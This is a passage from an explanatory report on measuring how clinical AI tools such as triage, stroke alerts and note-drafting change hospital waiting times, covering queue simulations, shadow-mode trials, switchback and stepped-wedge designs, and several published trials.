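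The model also falls short on step 3, reproducing the present process. Its inputs imply that before the AI, mean turnaround for a clot scan, including reading, was about 48 minutes in working hours and 15 minutes off-hours. The hospital's actual means were 69 and 45. Part of the gap may be time before a scan reached the list, or time when radiologists were busy with something else. If those delays stayed the same after the AI was introduced, they cancel out of the difference between the two means, so the predicted saving could still be right. To predict the turnaround time itself, a hospital would have to account for the missing 20 to 30 minutes.

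Finally, the simulation used one constant arrival rate for all working hours, although the actual rate varied a lot from day to day. By the researchers' figures, scans arrived too fast for three radiologists to keep up on roughly two days in five. Presumably, either the hospital had more people reading on those days or the backlog ran into the evening. A model that included the staff rota and hourly arrival rates could represent either case.

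### Two simulations from 2026

#### Reordering the queue for a CT scanner

A team at Stanford University simulated the wait for a CT scan, before there is any image for AI to read. When a doctor orders a scan, the team's model uses information from the emergency visit to predict whether the scan will show something that doctors need to act on. The hospital could then prioritize the patients whose scans are most likely to show such a finding. The team trained the model on nearly 314,000 visits between August 2020 and August 2024, according to DI Europe's *AI-Driven Triage Shortens CT Delays for Urgent Emergency Cases*.

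The simulation covered 131,027 CT studies. *AI-Driven Imaging Queue Prioritization in the Emergency Department* (Kim, 2026) reports results for 20,795 scans that the team had set aside for testing, and compares them with scanning in order of arrival.

| | Scans with an actionable finding | Other scans |
|---|---|---|
| Median wait | 10.8 minutes shorter | 5.8 minutes shorter |
| Wait exceeded by the slowest tenth | 43.3 minutes shorter (196.2 to 152.9) | 14.5 minutes longer |

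The share of actionable scans completed within an hour rose from 48.3% to 57.3%. Kim describes the effect on less urgent patients as minimal, and their median wait fell. But the added delay fell on those in that group who already waited longest, some of whom would wait almost 15 minutes more.

The predictions were only moderately accurate. Given one actionable scan and one non-actionable scan, the model ranked the actionable one higher about 77% of the time. Even so, the simulated policy achieved 80–87% of the benefit that perfect predictions would bring. This fits the calculations for triage software, in which an average product captured most of the possible saving.

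Nobody has tested the policy in a working emergency department. If staff already move obviously sick patients ahead of others, comparing the policy with strict order of arrival overstates the AI's benefit. Actionable findings also aren't always urgent, so a shorter wait for these scans doesn't necessarily prevent harm.

#### Converting risk scores into minutes

Baruah and Rathore simulated how much sooner radiologists would read head CT scans with bleeding if the reading list were ordered by each scan's estimated probability of bleeding. They trained a classifier on a public collection of head CT images to detect bleeding in single slices, combined the slice scores into one score per scan, and calibrated the scores. They then used these scores to order the reading list in a discrete-event simulation.

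This design lets a developer change the classifier and see how many minutes the change saves, rather than how much it improves accuracy. In the simulations, the time saved on scans with bleeding depended on staffing, arrival rate and prevalence as well as on the classifier.

Researchers can use a public image collection to measure how well a classifier ranks scans, but each hospital has to supply its own data on arrivals, reading times and staffing to simulate its queue. It also has to check the classifier on its own scans. The simulated time savings are a prediction for that hospital only after it has replaced the default settings with its own.

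### Getting inputs from shadow mode

A hospital can measure how an AI system performs on its own cases by running it in shadow mode, also called a silent trial, in which the system processes live cases but staff do not see its outputs. The trial shows how many cases the AI would flag, how often it fails to process one, and how long it takes. Processing time matters because a flag that arrives after the radiologist has opened the scan can't change when that scan is read.

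Bramley, Sharman and colleagues ran their software in shadow mode at seven hospital trusts in Greater Manchester (*Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, 2026). The software can report 124 findings on a chest X-ray, and each hospital must decide in advance which of them should move an X-ray up the list. In June and July 2024, the software processed 13,802 X-rays that family doctors had requested.

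Two months of X-rays would include few confirmed cancers, so the team estimated sensitivity from 1,282 earlier X-rays of patients with lung cancer. They compared three settings. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their figures using the priority-queue formulas, assuming one radiologist with a utilisation of 0.8 who interrupts other work for flagged X-rays.

| Findings that trigger priority | Cancers flagged | All X-rays flagged | Change in mean wait, cancers | Change in mean wait, unflagged X-rays |
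|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 90.8% | 10.8% | −88% | +12% |
| 32 | 95.9% | 21.6% | −90% | +26% |
| 41 | 97.3% | 37.9% | −85% | +54% |

The longest list of findings flags the most cancers but shortens their wait the least, because so many other X-rays share the fast queue. The clinicians chose the list of 32 findings, which also gives the shortest mean wait for cancers in this calculation. With the list of 18, the mean wait for cancers is almost as short and other patients are delayed half as much. Bramley and colleagues left the effect on reporting times to later studies.

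The share of X-rays flagged is a direct count, so it is a reliable input for a simulation. The sensitivity is less certain. The earlier X-rays included only cancers whose original report had described an abnormality, and up to a fifth of lung cancers do not show on a chest X-ray. The team also chose the findings using the same X-rays on which they measured performance, which tends to inflate the result, and some of the authors worked for the companies that supplied the software. The specificity depends on an assumed prevalence of 1%, but it hardly changed when the team tried values from 0.5% to 2%.

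Shadow mode can also reveal that a system doesn't work at a site. *The silent trial* describes an AI model that predicts whether a swollen kidney in an infant has an obstruction. The model scored 0.90 in development but 0.50 on live patients, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers found that the development and live data differed in the infants' ages, which kidney was obstructed and the image format. After they corrected for these differences, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent trials. A simulation that used the original score would have predicted a benefit, even though the model did no better than chance on live patients.

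#### What shadow mode leaves out

Shadow mode hides the AI's outputs from staff, so it can't show whether radiologists will act on the flags, whether the AI's marks will slow their reading, or whether they will stop trusting it after many false alarms. *Dimensions of Human-Machine Combination* argues that whether an evaluation has people respond to the tool predicts success in practice better than any other feature of the evaluation.

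A radiologist's response to an AI's flags can affect the time saved more than the AI's accuracy does. In the worked example of triage with one radiologist, the AI saved diseased patients 35.8 minutes on average. A perfectly accurate AI would have saved them only about three minutes more, but if the radiologist had ignored half the flags at random, the saving would have fallen to about 16 minutes.

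Until staff have used the system, the analyst can only simulate a range of ways they might respond to it. A live test with a few radiologists would narrow that range. The analyst also has little guidance on how to run the silent stage. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, cites an earlier review which found that no formal guidance exists and that researchers name and report silent trials in different ways.

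### Judging a simulation

Simulation reports often give readers too little information to judge the simulation. In *Strengthening the reporting of empirical simulation studies*, Monks, Currie and colleagues (2018) cite a review of 114 simulations of mobile networks, 93% of which were reported without mentioning the problem of starting with an empty system. They responded with STRESS, a set of 20-item checklists for reporting simulations. The checklist for discrete-event models, which the research project STARS reproduces, covers the purpose, logic, data, experiments, software and access to the code.

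Complete reporting doesn't make a model correct, so a reader should also check the following:

- Whether the model reproduces waits that the analyst did not use to set it up. *Credible practice of modeling and simulation in healthcare* distinguishes this test, validation, from verification, which checks that the program carries out its own mathematics correctly. Agreement with a queueing formula is only verification. *Reporting Quality of Discrete Event Simulations in Healthcare* singles out validation as the part that modellers most need to report better.
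- Whether the simulated staff behave like real ones. *Discretionary Task Ordering*, a study of 2.4 million radiology diagnoses, found that doctors departed from the assigned order to group similar cases and to do quick ones first, and that this lowered their productivity. A model in which everyone follows the list may be wrong about both the present waits and the effect of the AI.
- Which inputs the analyst measured at the site, and which came from elsewhere or from someone's estimate. Staffing and working time deserve the closest look when utilisation is above about 0.8.
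- Whether the stated range covers uncertain inputs or only chance variation between runs. An analyst can make the second kind of range as narrow as desired by running the program for longer.
- Whether the results include the slowest cases and the groups that the AI does not help.
- Whether the analyst recorded the prediction before launch and compared it with what happened.

A reader who has the code can also replace a doubtful input. Published code is still uncommon in related fields. Monks and colleagues cite a survey of 2,367 publications on agent-based models, which simulate interacting individuals, and only 10% made their code available. *DES RAP Book* (Heather, Monks and colleagues, 2025) is a free guide for analysts who want to build models that others can rerun, with methods in Python and R.

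## Choosing a fair comparison when cases share a queue

An evaluator can check a simulation's prediction by comparing real cases handled with and without the AI. Researchers running a drug trial can assign each patient to a group at random because a drug given to one patient rarely affects another. But moving one scan up a reading list pushes other scans down. Statisticians call it interference when treating one case changes the result of another.

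### How a shared list distorts a trial

The worked example in the section on prioritisation has one radiologist, 10-minute scans and a utilisation of 0.8. Suppose the hospital runs a trial in which a random half of the scans go through the triage software, but all the scans stay on the same list.

The software flags 19.4% of the scans it analyzes, which is now 9.7% of the whole list. Flagged scans take up 0.8 × 0.097 = 0.078 of the radiologist's time, so they wait 0.8 minutes on average. The mean wait over all scans stays at 40 minutes, so unflagged scans wait 44.2 minutes on average.

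| Mean wait (minutes) | Trial, with AI | Trial, without AI | Apparent effect | Effect of full deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased patients | 3.0 | 44.2 | −41.2 | −35.8 |
| Disease-free patients | 39.4 | 44.2 | −4.8 | +4.0 |
| All patients | 35.8 | 44.2 | −8.4 | 0 |

The trial overstates the time saved for diseased patients by 5.4 minutes. Of this, 4.2 minutes come from the trial making its control group wait longer, and 1.2 minutes come from flagged scans competing with fewer other flagged scans than they would after full deployment.

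The other two rows are more misleading. Full deployment would make disease-free patients wait 4 minutes longer, but in the trial they seem to wait almost 5 minutes less. Reordering the list can't reduce the average wait, yet the software seems to cut it by more than 8 minutes. A smaller trial doesn't solve the problem. If only 5% of scans went through the software, the control group would wait only 0.4 minutes longer than before, but the apparent reduction in the average wait for all patients would still be 7.8 minutes.

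Interference can also hide a benefit. Suppose a different tool doesn't change the order in which scans are read but shortens each reading from 10 minutes to 9. Used on every scan, it would cut mean turnaround from 50 minutes to 32. If only half the scans get it, both halves wait about 30 minutes to be read, because the faster readings shorten the queue for all scans. The trial would then show a difference of only one minute, the time saved on each reading.

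Both errors occur in practice on computer networks, where data packets queue for a shared link. *Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks* (Spang, Hannan and colleagues, 2021) reports a laboratory test with ten applications. Those that opened two connections instead of one received twice as much data per second, which left less for the rest. When all ten opened two connections, each received the same amount as when all ten had used one.

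With Netflix, they also tested a cap on video quality known to relieve congestion when applied widely. In a trial on a fraction of the traffic, the capped traffic had 5% more delay and received data 5% more slowly. Capping had freed capacity, but the uncapped traffic could use it too.

In *Experimentation for Different Scheduling Policies on Queues*, Jia, Johari and colleagues (2026) found the same kind of underestimate when a data centre randomly assigns each task to one of two rules for choosing a server, because tasks under the worse rule benefit from the shorter queues that the better rule creates. The margin of error may be wrong too. *When Does Interference Matter?* (2024) shows that when customers compete for limited stock, randomising them individually biases both the estimated effect and its estimated variance. *Operational Dosage* (2024) adds that limited staff capacity affects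 a trial's chance of detecting a benefit.

### Comparing five designs

Before a hospital buys an AI system for its whole list, it needs to know how results would differ if every case went through the system rather than none. Spang and colleagues call this difference the total treatment effect. The five designs below differ in how closely they estimate it.

#### Before and after

In a before-and-after comparison, the hospital measures waits for some months, installs the AI and measures again. Every case in the second period goes through the AI, so there is no control group on the same list whose waits the AI could distort. However, the difference in waits also includes the effects of anything else that changed between the periods. A hospital may buy AI when its waits are unusually long, in which case they would probably have improved anyway.

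Woznitza and colleagues describe two studies of AI for chest X-rays. In a Scottish evaluation with 68 lung cancers, the mean time to treatment fell from 58 days to 51, but the service had also added a radiologist, administrative support and someone to guide patients through the pathway. At another hospital trust, the time from X-ray to CT fell from 6 days to 3.6 during an extensive redesign of the pathway. Neither study can separate the effect of the AI from the effects of the other changes.

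A common remedy is to subtract the trend in cases that the AI doesn't handle. Those cases must come from a different queue. If they share the radiologist's list, prioritisation makes them wait longer, and subtracting their trend exaggerates the benefit.

This design takes few resources and suits a first look, or a change that the hospital can't reverse. Its results are more convincing if the hospital records staffing and case numbers in both periods and changes nothing else.

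#### Randomising single cases

This design estimates the advantage of having the AI while others on the same list do not. It gives the most statistical precision for a given budget, because each case is an almost independent observation. It suits outcomes that don't depend on the queue, such as the quality of a decision or the minutes of work on one case. The Swedish breast-screening trial could assign women individually because the number of readings per woman and the cancers found didn't depend on who else was waiting.

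Randomising staff instead of cases doesn't make the comparison fair if all the staff draw from the same queue. If the AI makes half the doctors faster, they take more patients from the queue, and the other doctors' patients wait less too.

A hospital that must start small can at least look for interference. Spang and colleagues suggest raising the share of treated cases in stages and watching the untreated ones. In the worked example, the mean wait for untreated scans would rise from 40.4 minutes when 5% of scans get the AI to 44.2 minutes when half do.

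#### Randomising whole sites

Hospitals can be randomly assigned to use the AI for every case or for none. Comparing the two groups estimates the total treatment effect directly, as long as the hospitals don't share staff or send each other patients. The unit to randomise is the queue, so if one team reads scans for three hospitals, the three count as a single site.

The main drawback is lower precision. Cases at one hospital share staff and equipment, so they resemble each other. If the correlation between them is only 0.02, 1,000 scans from one hospital give about as much information about the hospital average as 48 independent scans. With four or six sites, chance differences in staffing can easily outweigh the effect of the AI. The design works best when many similar sites are available, and when staff need months to adapt to the AI or its effects appear late.

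#### Switchback

A site can turn the AI on and off for everyone in randomly chosen periods. The site serves as its own control, so permanent differences between hospitals don't affect the comparison. This design estimates the total treatment effect if the queue adjusts quickly after each switch. The usual source of bias is carryover, the effect of one period on the next.

A switchback suits software that staff can easily turn on and off and that affects waits within hours or days. It can't measure slow changes, such as radiologists losing trust in the flags, because each period is too short.

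#### Stepped-wedge

All sites start without the AI and adopt it at different times in random order. This suits an organisation that has decided to introduce the AI everywhere but can't do so at once. More sites use the AI in later periods, so the analysis has to separate its effect from general trends. The next section covers how to do this.

| Design | Estimates | Main bias | Main cost | Choose it when |
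|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before and after | Change between two periods | Anything else that changed | Low | The change is irreversible or a rough answer is enough |
| Single cases | Advantage over others in the same queue | Interference | Low, needs fewest cases | The outcome doesn't depend on waiting |
| Whole sites | Full use compared with none | Chance differences between few sites | Many sites | Effects are slow and sites are plentiful |
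| Switchback | Full use compared with none, in the short term | Carryover | Repeated switching, lost transition data | The AI is easy to switch and queues adjust quickly |
| Stepped-wedge | Full use compared with none, during a roll-out | Trends over time | Long trial at several sites | Every site will get the AI anyway |

### How long should a switchback period be?

The choice of comparison depends mainly on how long a backlog lasts. In the worked example, the radiologist can read 6 scans an hour and 4.8 arrive, which leaves spare capacity for 1.2. If a period ends with 10 more scans waiting than usual, the excess takes about 8 hours to clear. At a utilisation of 0.95, the spare capacity is only 0.3 scans an hour, and clearing the same excess takes about 33 hours. Backlogs therefore carry over most in busy departments, where AI can also save the most time.

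Longer periods reduce the effect of carryover but give fewer comparisons. A 12-week trial has 84 periods if it switches daily and 12 if it switches weekly. With 12 periods, one week of high staff sickness can change the result.

*Data-Driven Switchback Experiments* (Xiong, Chin and Taylor, 2024) tested candidate designs on past data from a ride-sharing company. The best design reduced the mean squared error, which combines bias and random error, by 33% compared with the company's usual one. Its periods were twice as long on average and varied in length. Balancing the two conditions across times of day and days of the week helped most. In a hospital, this would mean, for example, running the AI and control conditions on the same number of Mondays.

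Short periods can give misleading results. In the same data, 68% of the effects that Xiong and colleagues estimated changed sign depending on how long the new policy had been running. Higher fares, for example, first put riders off and later attract more drivers. AI drafting could show a similar reversal, because drafts save time today but missed errors cause rework a week later. If a trial switched the AI on or off at random each day, about half of that rework would fall on days without the AI. This would make the AI look better than it is, unless the evaluators traced each piece of rework to the original case.

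#### Did reporting delays blur LungIMPACT?

LungIMPACT, which found faster reports but no faster diagnoses, is a switchback with one-day periods, Monday to Friday. But more than half the X-rays waited over 24 hours for a report, and a quarter waited about four days or longer. Many X-rays from "off" days must therefore have been waiting alongside flagged X-rays from later "on" days.

To that extent, the trial resembled one that randomises single cases. If reporting capacity was fixed, flagged X-rays delayed those left over from "off" days, and the 13-hour difference in median reporting time overstates what full deployment would achieve. If staff worked extra hours to handle the flags, "off" days may have benefited from a shorter backlog, and the difference would then understate the effect. It isn't clear from the published figures which happened. Woznitza and colleagues could check by comparing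 "off" days followed by another "off" day with "off" days followed by an "on" day. Longer reporting times in the second group would suggest interference.

This problem probably doesn't explain why diagnoses came no sooner. Patients from both kinds of day also shared the CT scanners. If earlier reports had moved some patients up the CT queue, others would have moved down, and the trial would have exaggerated the benefit rather than hidden it. The trial could have missed a harm, though, because if prioritisation led to more CT requests, the longer queue would have delayed both groups equally.

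Longer periods would have reduced the blurring but left fewer periods to compare. The trial ran for 76 weeks at up to five sites, so two-week periods would have given at most 190 periods, instead of about 1,900 site-days. Single days were a reasonable choice for balancing staffing.

#### Dropping the transition

Evaluators can also discard the data collected just after each switch, while the queue is adjusting. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (Hu and Wager, 2022) tested this in a ride-sharing simulation based on New York taxi trips. The simulated company switched between two rules for dispatching drivers over 100 periods of 4,000 seconds each. The table gives the errors in estimated profit.

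| Data dropped after each switch | Bias | Standard error | Share of 95% confidence intervals containing the true effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.64 | 2.60 | 78% |
| First 800 seconds | 0.56 | 2.69 | 92% |
| First 1,600 seconds | 0.16 | 2.88 | 90% |

Dropping a fifth of the data removed almost four-fifths of the bias and raised the standard error by only 3%. Observations from the same period are similar, so precision depends more on the number of periods than on the amount of data in each. In another simulation, where the system adjusted slowly, none of the intervals from the ordinary analysis contained the true effect.

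Hu and Wager show that if evaluators keep all the data and the effect varies over time, the error shrinks only with the cube root of the trial's length, even with the best choice of period. Halving the error would then take a trial eight times as long. If evaluators drop some of the data, and the effect is stable enough for the missing data not to matter, halving the error takes a trial little more than four times as long.

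The dropped hours may differ from the rest. A hospital that switched policies every Monday and discarded Monday's data would learn nothing about the day it handles the weekend's backlog. When a coin toss sets the policy for each period, the policy often stays the same from one period to the next. Hu and Wager's corrected estimator keeps the early data from those unchanged periods and gives them about double weight, to stand in for the early data it drops after a switch. In the taxi simulation with 800-second transitions, its bias was 0.40 and its standard error was 2.75.

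A scan that arrives an hour before the AI is turned on may spend most of its wait under the new policy, so evaluators who assign each wait to the period when the scan arrived also need to drop scans that arrived shortly before a switch. Alternatively, they can count the diseased and disease-free scans on the list every hour and use Little's law to convert the average counts into average waits. They then only have to deal with the transition after each switch.

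#### Designing for a known carryover

In *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments*, Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao (2020) assume a length for the carryover and find the design with the smallest worst-case error, without modelling how the queue works. In that design, a fair coin toss chooses the policy about once per carryover length, except that the first and last periods are twice as long. If carryover lasts two days and the trial lasts twelve, the tosses come at the start of days 1, 5, 7 and 9. The analysis uses only days on which the policy was the same as on both of the previous two days.

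Underestimating how long carryover lasts is worse than overestimating it. In one simulation, carryover lasted two periods and the true effect was 3. An analyst who assumed one period got an estimate of only 2. An analyst who assumed three periods got 3 on average, but with a variance 50% higher than if they had correctly assumed two.

Evaluators can test an assumed carryover length by running two experiments designed for different lengths and comparing the estimates. Bojinov and colleagues suggest that each experiment should last more than 100 times the carryover length. If carryover lasts four days, each experiment would take over a year, so most hospitals would have to rely on what they know about their backlog instead.

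A backlog also fades gradually instead of ending after a fixed number of days, so Hu and Wager's approach looks better for it. In their taxi simulation with 4,000-second periods, an estimator similar to that of Bojinov and colleagues had a standard error of 3.75, compared with 2.69 for simply dropping the first 800 seconds.

### Using a queueing model to analyse the data

The methods above don't use knowledge of how the queue works. In *Experimenting Under Stochastic Congestion*, Li, Johari and colleagues (2026) ask whether an analyst who has that knowledge can learn more from the same data. In their model, customers see a price and the length of the queue, then decide whether to join. One server handles them in order of arrival. The analyst wants to know how a small price change would affect the number of customers served per hour.

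The ordinary switchback analysis counts the customers who join in high-price periods and in low-price periods. This is inefficient because the number who join also depends on the queue's length, which varies a lot by chance. Li and colleagues compare the ordinary analysis with two alternatives.

One method uses the server's idle time. In a stable queue, customers served per hour = service rate × (1 − share of time idle), so the analyst can measure how the price affects idle time and use that to calculate its effect on customers served. This requires little more than a constant average service rate and a server who works whenever someone is waiting. In the simplest queue, the method's variance is twice that of the ordinary analysis, so it is not always an improvement.

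The other alternative compares the two prices separately at each queue length. Among customers who find three people waiting, for example, the analyst compares how many join at the high price and at the low price. Both groups face the same queue, so congestion left by earlier customers doesn't distort the comparison. The analyst then uses the equations of the queue to calculate how these differences would change its usual length and therefore later customers' decisions. In large samples, the variance of this estimator is never higher than that of the ordinary analysis, and the two variances are equal only if customers join at the same rate however long the queue is.

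This method also allows individual customers to be randomised, because the queueing equations supply the indirect effect that a simple comparison misses. Li and colleagues simulated four weeks with arrival rates from a hospital's emergency department. Randomising individual patients and analysing the results in six-hour windows, so that arrival rates were fairly steady within each, gave the smallest error of the combinations they tried. However, the simulated patients decided whether to join the queue by a formula that fitted the model, so the simulation doesn't show how the method performs when the model is wrong.

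Jia and colleagues correct the bias from single-task randomisation differently, by adding up each task's effect on the tasks that follow it. This removes much of the bias, but the estimates' standard deviation was generally 50 to 500 times that of the simple comparison. They reduce this noise by combining data on queue length and response time, which Little's law connects.

None of these estimators can be applied directly to AI triage. Li and colleagues assume one server, exponential service times, service in order of arrival and a small change in price. Triage software changes the order of service and is either on or off. Their model is closer to an AI system that answers some support requests itself and so changes how many people join the queue for a human. Even then, the method would estimate the effect of slightly adjusting how many requests the AI takes, not the effect of introducing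 the AI.

A wrong model can also give a precise but false answer. Suppose a change raises the number of cases served from 4.2 to 4.8 an hour, and staff who normally handle 6 an hour when busy speed up to 6.4 under the extra pressure. Their idle time falls from 30% to 25%. An analyst who assumes a constant 6 an hour would calculate from the fall in idle time that the change added 0.3 cases an hour, half the true figure. If the trial is a switchback, the analyst can also compute the ordinary estimate from the same data. A difference between the two estimates that is too large to be chance suggests that the model doesn't fit.

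## Running and analysing a stepped-wedge trial

In a stepped-wedge trial, sites adopt the AI at different times in random order, so the analyst has to separate its effect from everything else that changes during the roll-out.

### The trial as a grid

The table shows an invented trial with four hospitals and five periods. One hospital switches to using the AI at the start of each period from period 2 onwards. Each cell gives the mean wait for a scan in minutes. Waits fall by 2 minutes per period at every hospital even without the AI, and the AI shortens them by another 10 minutes.

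| Hospital | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Period 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 48 (AI) | 46 (AI) | 44 (AI) | 42 (AI) |
| B | 60 | 58 | 46 (AI) | 44 (AI) | 42 (AI) |
| C | 60 | 58 | 56 | 44 (AI) | 42 (AI) |
| D | 60 | 58 | 56 | 54 | 42 (AI) |

Waits average 44 minutes in the ten cells with AI and 58 minutes in the ten without it, so an analyst who pools them would report an effect of −14 minutes. Four of those minutes come from the general improvement, because waits drop by 2 minutes per period and the cells with AI fall two periods later on average.

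Comparing hospitals within the same period removes this error. In period 3, the hospitals with AI average 46 minutes and the others 56, a difference of −10 minutes. The difference is the same in periods 2 and 4. This comparison is impossible in periods 1 and 5, because no hospital has the AI in period 1 and all of them have it in period 5. *Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial* calls comparisons within a period "vertical" and comparisons of a site before and after its switch "horizontal", and only the vertical ones preserve the randomisation.

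Ignoring trends over time can reverse a trial's result. Hemming, Taljaard and Forbes (2017), in *Analysis of cluster randomised stepped wedge trials with repeated cross-sectional samples*, re-analysed a trial in which ten teams of midwives received training to offer a procedure that reduces the need to induce labour. The training seemed to help, but the estimated effect reversed when they adjusted for the general trend. They also cite a review that found time effects mentioned in the analysis of only 61 of 102 stepped-wedge trials.

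### The standard model

Vertical comparisons alone go wrong when sites differ permanently. If waits at hospital D were always 10 minutes longer than in the table, the differences in periods 2, 3 and 4 would be about −13, −15 and −20 minutes. The standard model, which Hussey and Hughes proposed in 2007, therefore allows for both sites and periods:

wait = site effect + period effect + AI effect + error

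- The site effect is the part of the wait that belongs to one hospital throughout the trial, such as the extra 10 minutes at D.
- The period effect is whatever a period adds or removes at every site, with or without AI. The analyst estimates a separate value for each period, so the trend need not be a straight line.
- The AI effect applies only to cases at a site that has switched.
- The error is the remaining difference between one case and another.

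With these terms, the analyst can use D's own history. If hospital A is 10 minutes faster than D in period 1 and 20 minutes faster in period 2, after A has switched, the change in the gap is the AI effect of −10 minutes.

As Hemming and colleagues point out, the model assumes that all sites share one trend and that the AI has its full effect at once and keeps it. It also assumes that two cases at the same site are equally similar whether they arrive on the same day or a year apart. The usual measure of this similarity is the intracluster correlation:

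correlation = variance between sites / (variance between sites + variance between cases at one site)

#### Why more cases can't replace more sites

As in a switchback trial, permanent differences between sites cancel out, but temporary ones do not. If two radiologists at hospital B are ill during period 3, all of B's cases in that period wait longer, and collecting more cases from that period only gives a more precise estimate of the longer wait. Hemming and colleagues extend the model with a random term for each site in each period to represent such fluctuations.

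The next table gives the standard error of the AI effect in the four-hospital design, assuming that individual waits at a site have a standard deviation of 40 minutes and that each site's mean wait varies from period to period with a standard deviation of 5 minutes.

| Sites | Cases per site per period | Total cases | Standard error (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 2,000 | 5.2 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 20,000 | 4.2 |
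| 8 | 100 | 4,000 | 3.7 |

Doubling the number of sites improves precision more than collecting ten times as many cases at the original four. With a standard error of 5.2 minutes, even a true saving of 10 minutes would be of borderline statistical significance.

### The Houston stroke trial

One of the early randomised tests of AI alerts in a working hospital process took place in and around Houston, Texas, from January 2021 to February 2022. In *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times*, Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues (2023) studied Viz.ai software that checks brain scans for large arteries blocked by clots. Doctors can remove these clots through a catheter, and patients do better the sooner the procedure starts.

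The software analysed scans at four stroke centres from the beginning, but each centre received the results only after its switch date. From then on, the whole stroke team got an alert on their phones, usually within five minutes of the scan, and could view the images and discuss the patient in a group chat. The first period lasted about four months, and the centres switched six weeks apart.

The main outcome was the time from the patient's arrival to the start of clot removal. The median was 100 minutes before the switch and 88 after. The main analysis, which adjusted for age, sex and stroke severity, estimated a reduction of 11.2 minutes (confidence interval 4.2 to 18.2). The time from the start of the scan to the start of clot removal fell by 9.8 minutes, so most of the reduction came after the scan began.

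Summaries of the trial give either 243 or 443 patients. The larger figure is the number before the researchers excluded 158 patients transferred from other hospitals, 39 who had their stroke in hospital and 3 who were in another trial. Of the 243 patients analysed, 131 came before their centre's switch, 103 came after it and 9 came during a two-week transition that the researchers counted as "before".

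#### How strong is the result?

The main analysis did not include a period effect, and leaving that out changed the estimate from −10 to −14 in the worked example. When Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues added the number of months since the start of the trial, the estimated saving hardly changed, at 11.3 minutes, but the confidence interval widened by half (0.5 to 22.1). So a steady trend probably doesn't explain the saving, but the size of the saving is much less certain than the main result suggests.

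The randomisation was also limited, because the researchers put the academic hospital last to give its many trainees more preparation. That left only six possible orders for the other three hospitals. Even if the AI had no effect, the actual order would have a one in six chance of producing the largest apparent effect. A test based on the randomisation alone could therefore never give a p-value below 1/6, or about 0.17. The much smaller p-value in the paper depends on the model's assumptions.

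Deaths fell from 31% to 13%, far more than an 11-minute saving could plausibly achieve. There was no clear difference in how many patients were living independently after 90 days. The patients treated after the switch may have been less ill in ways the researchers didn't adjust for, and that could have affected treatment times too.

Another possible problem is that the trial included only patients who had a clot removed. If the alerts had led doctors to treat more people, the two groups would have contained different kinds of patients. A companion analysis, *Effect Of Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection On Endovascular Therapy Treatment Rate* (Sheth and colleagues, 2023), gives some reassurance because it found no significant change in the share of patients who had the procedure.

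Later evidence is consistent with this. *Automated Emergent Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Using Viz.ai Software and Its Impact*, a meta-analysis of 12 studies with 15,595 patients, found that the time from arrival to clot removal was half a standard deviation shorter with the software, which would be about 13 minutes in Houston. However, Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues say that earlier research on such software was mostly before-and-after studies at single hospitals, where other efforts to speed up stroke care could produce the same improvement.

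#### The AI or the messaging?

Each centre got the alerts and the group chat on the same day, so the trial can't separate their effects. The alerts may have helped because they often arrived before anyone had looked at the scan. The chat may have helped because it let the anaesthetist, the transport team and the surgeon prepare at the same time. Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues add that staff may have hurried because others could see how long they took. In an earlier study without AI, sending treatment times to everyone's pager sped up another stroke treatment.

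A later analysis of 101 patients from the trial compared treatment times with how staff used the app. *Workflow Improvements From Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Algorithms* (Ebirim, Le and Samaha, 2026) reports that the time to clot removal was 2.6 minutes shorter for each additional comment per patient (confidence interval 0.1 to 5.1). The number of users per patient made no clear difference. This suggests that discussion in the app mattered, but the number of comments was not randomised, and well-organised teams may both write more and work faster.

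A better test would introduce the two parts separately. *Time-varying treatment effect models in stepped-wedge cluster-randomized trials with multiple interventions* (2025) describes factorial designs, in which some sites start with one part, some start with the other, and all end up with both. If a hospital group only wants to know whether the AI is worth its price, it could install the group chat everywhere first and then add the alerts one hospital at a time.

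### AI note-taking in Wisconsin

The unit that switches can also be a single person. Majid Afshar, Mary Ryan Baumann and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin tested software that listens to a patient's visit and drafts the clinical note. They randomly assigned 66 practitioners to start using it after 6, 12 or 18 weeks of a 24-week trial. Note-taking suits this design because one doctor's notes don't have to wait for another's. *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations to Monitor and Evaluate Ambient Artificial Intelligence* explains that rolling the software out to everybody at once was impractical. The hospital had bought the licences regardless of the trial.

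| Outcome | Change with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustion and disengagement (5-point scale) | −0.44 points | −0.62 to −0.25 |
| Professional fulfilment | +0.14 points | 0.004 to 0.28 |
| Time on notes | −22 minutes a day | −33 to −10 |
| Work outside working hours | −30 minutes a day | −54 to −5 |

These figures come from Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*, with hours converted to minutes. The first two rows were the trial's primary outcomes. The gain in fulfilment had a p-value of 0.04 but was not counted as significant, probably because a trial with two primary outcomes needs a stricter threshold than the usual 0.05.

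The saving in work outside working hours is also fragile, because it lost statistical significance when the researchers removed the top 3% of daily observations. Some of those observations might be errors, such as a record left open overnight, and others might be real late nights, which the software should prevent. In NIH Collaboratory's *New Podcast Episode Considers Impact of New Digital Technologies on Pragmatic Trial Design* (2026), Baumann said the volume of data made it hard to tell whether something odd had happened on a particular day.

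The practitioners wrote 71,487 notes, 38% of them with the AI. On this schedule, they had access to the AI for half of their time in the trial. If they wrote notes at a steady rate, they used it for about three-quarters of the notes they wrote while they had access. The results therefore show the effect of having the AI available, and the effect of using it for every note could be larger or smaller.

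Exhaustion is the trial's clearest result, but practitioners rated it themselves and knew whether they had the AI. They had also volunteered, and those in the last group waited 18 weeks for a tool they wanted. Disappointment could have raised their exhaustion scores before they got it, which would make the AI look better. Time spent on notes doesn't have this problem because the data come from the record system. The university has since expanded from 66 licences to more than 600.

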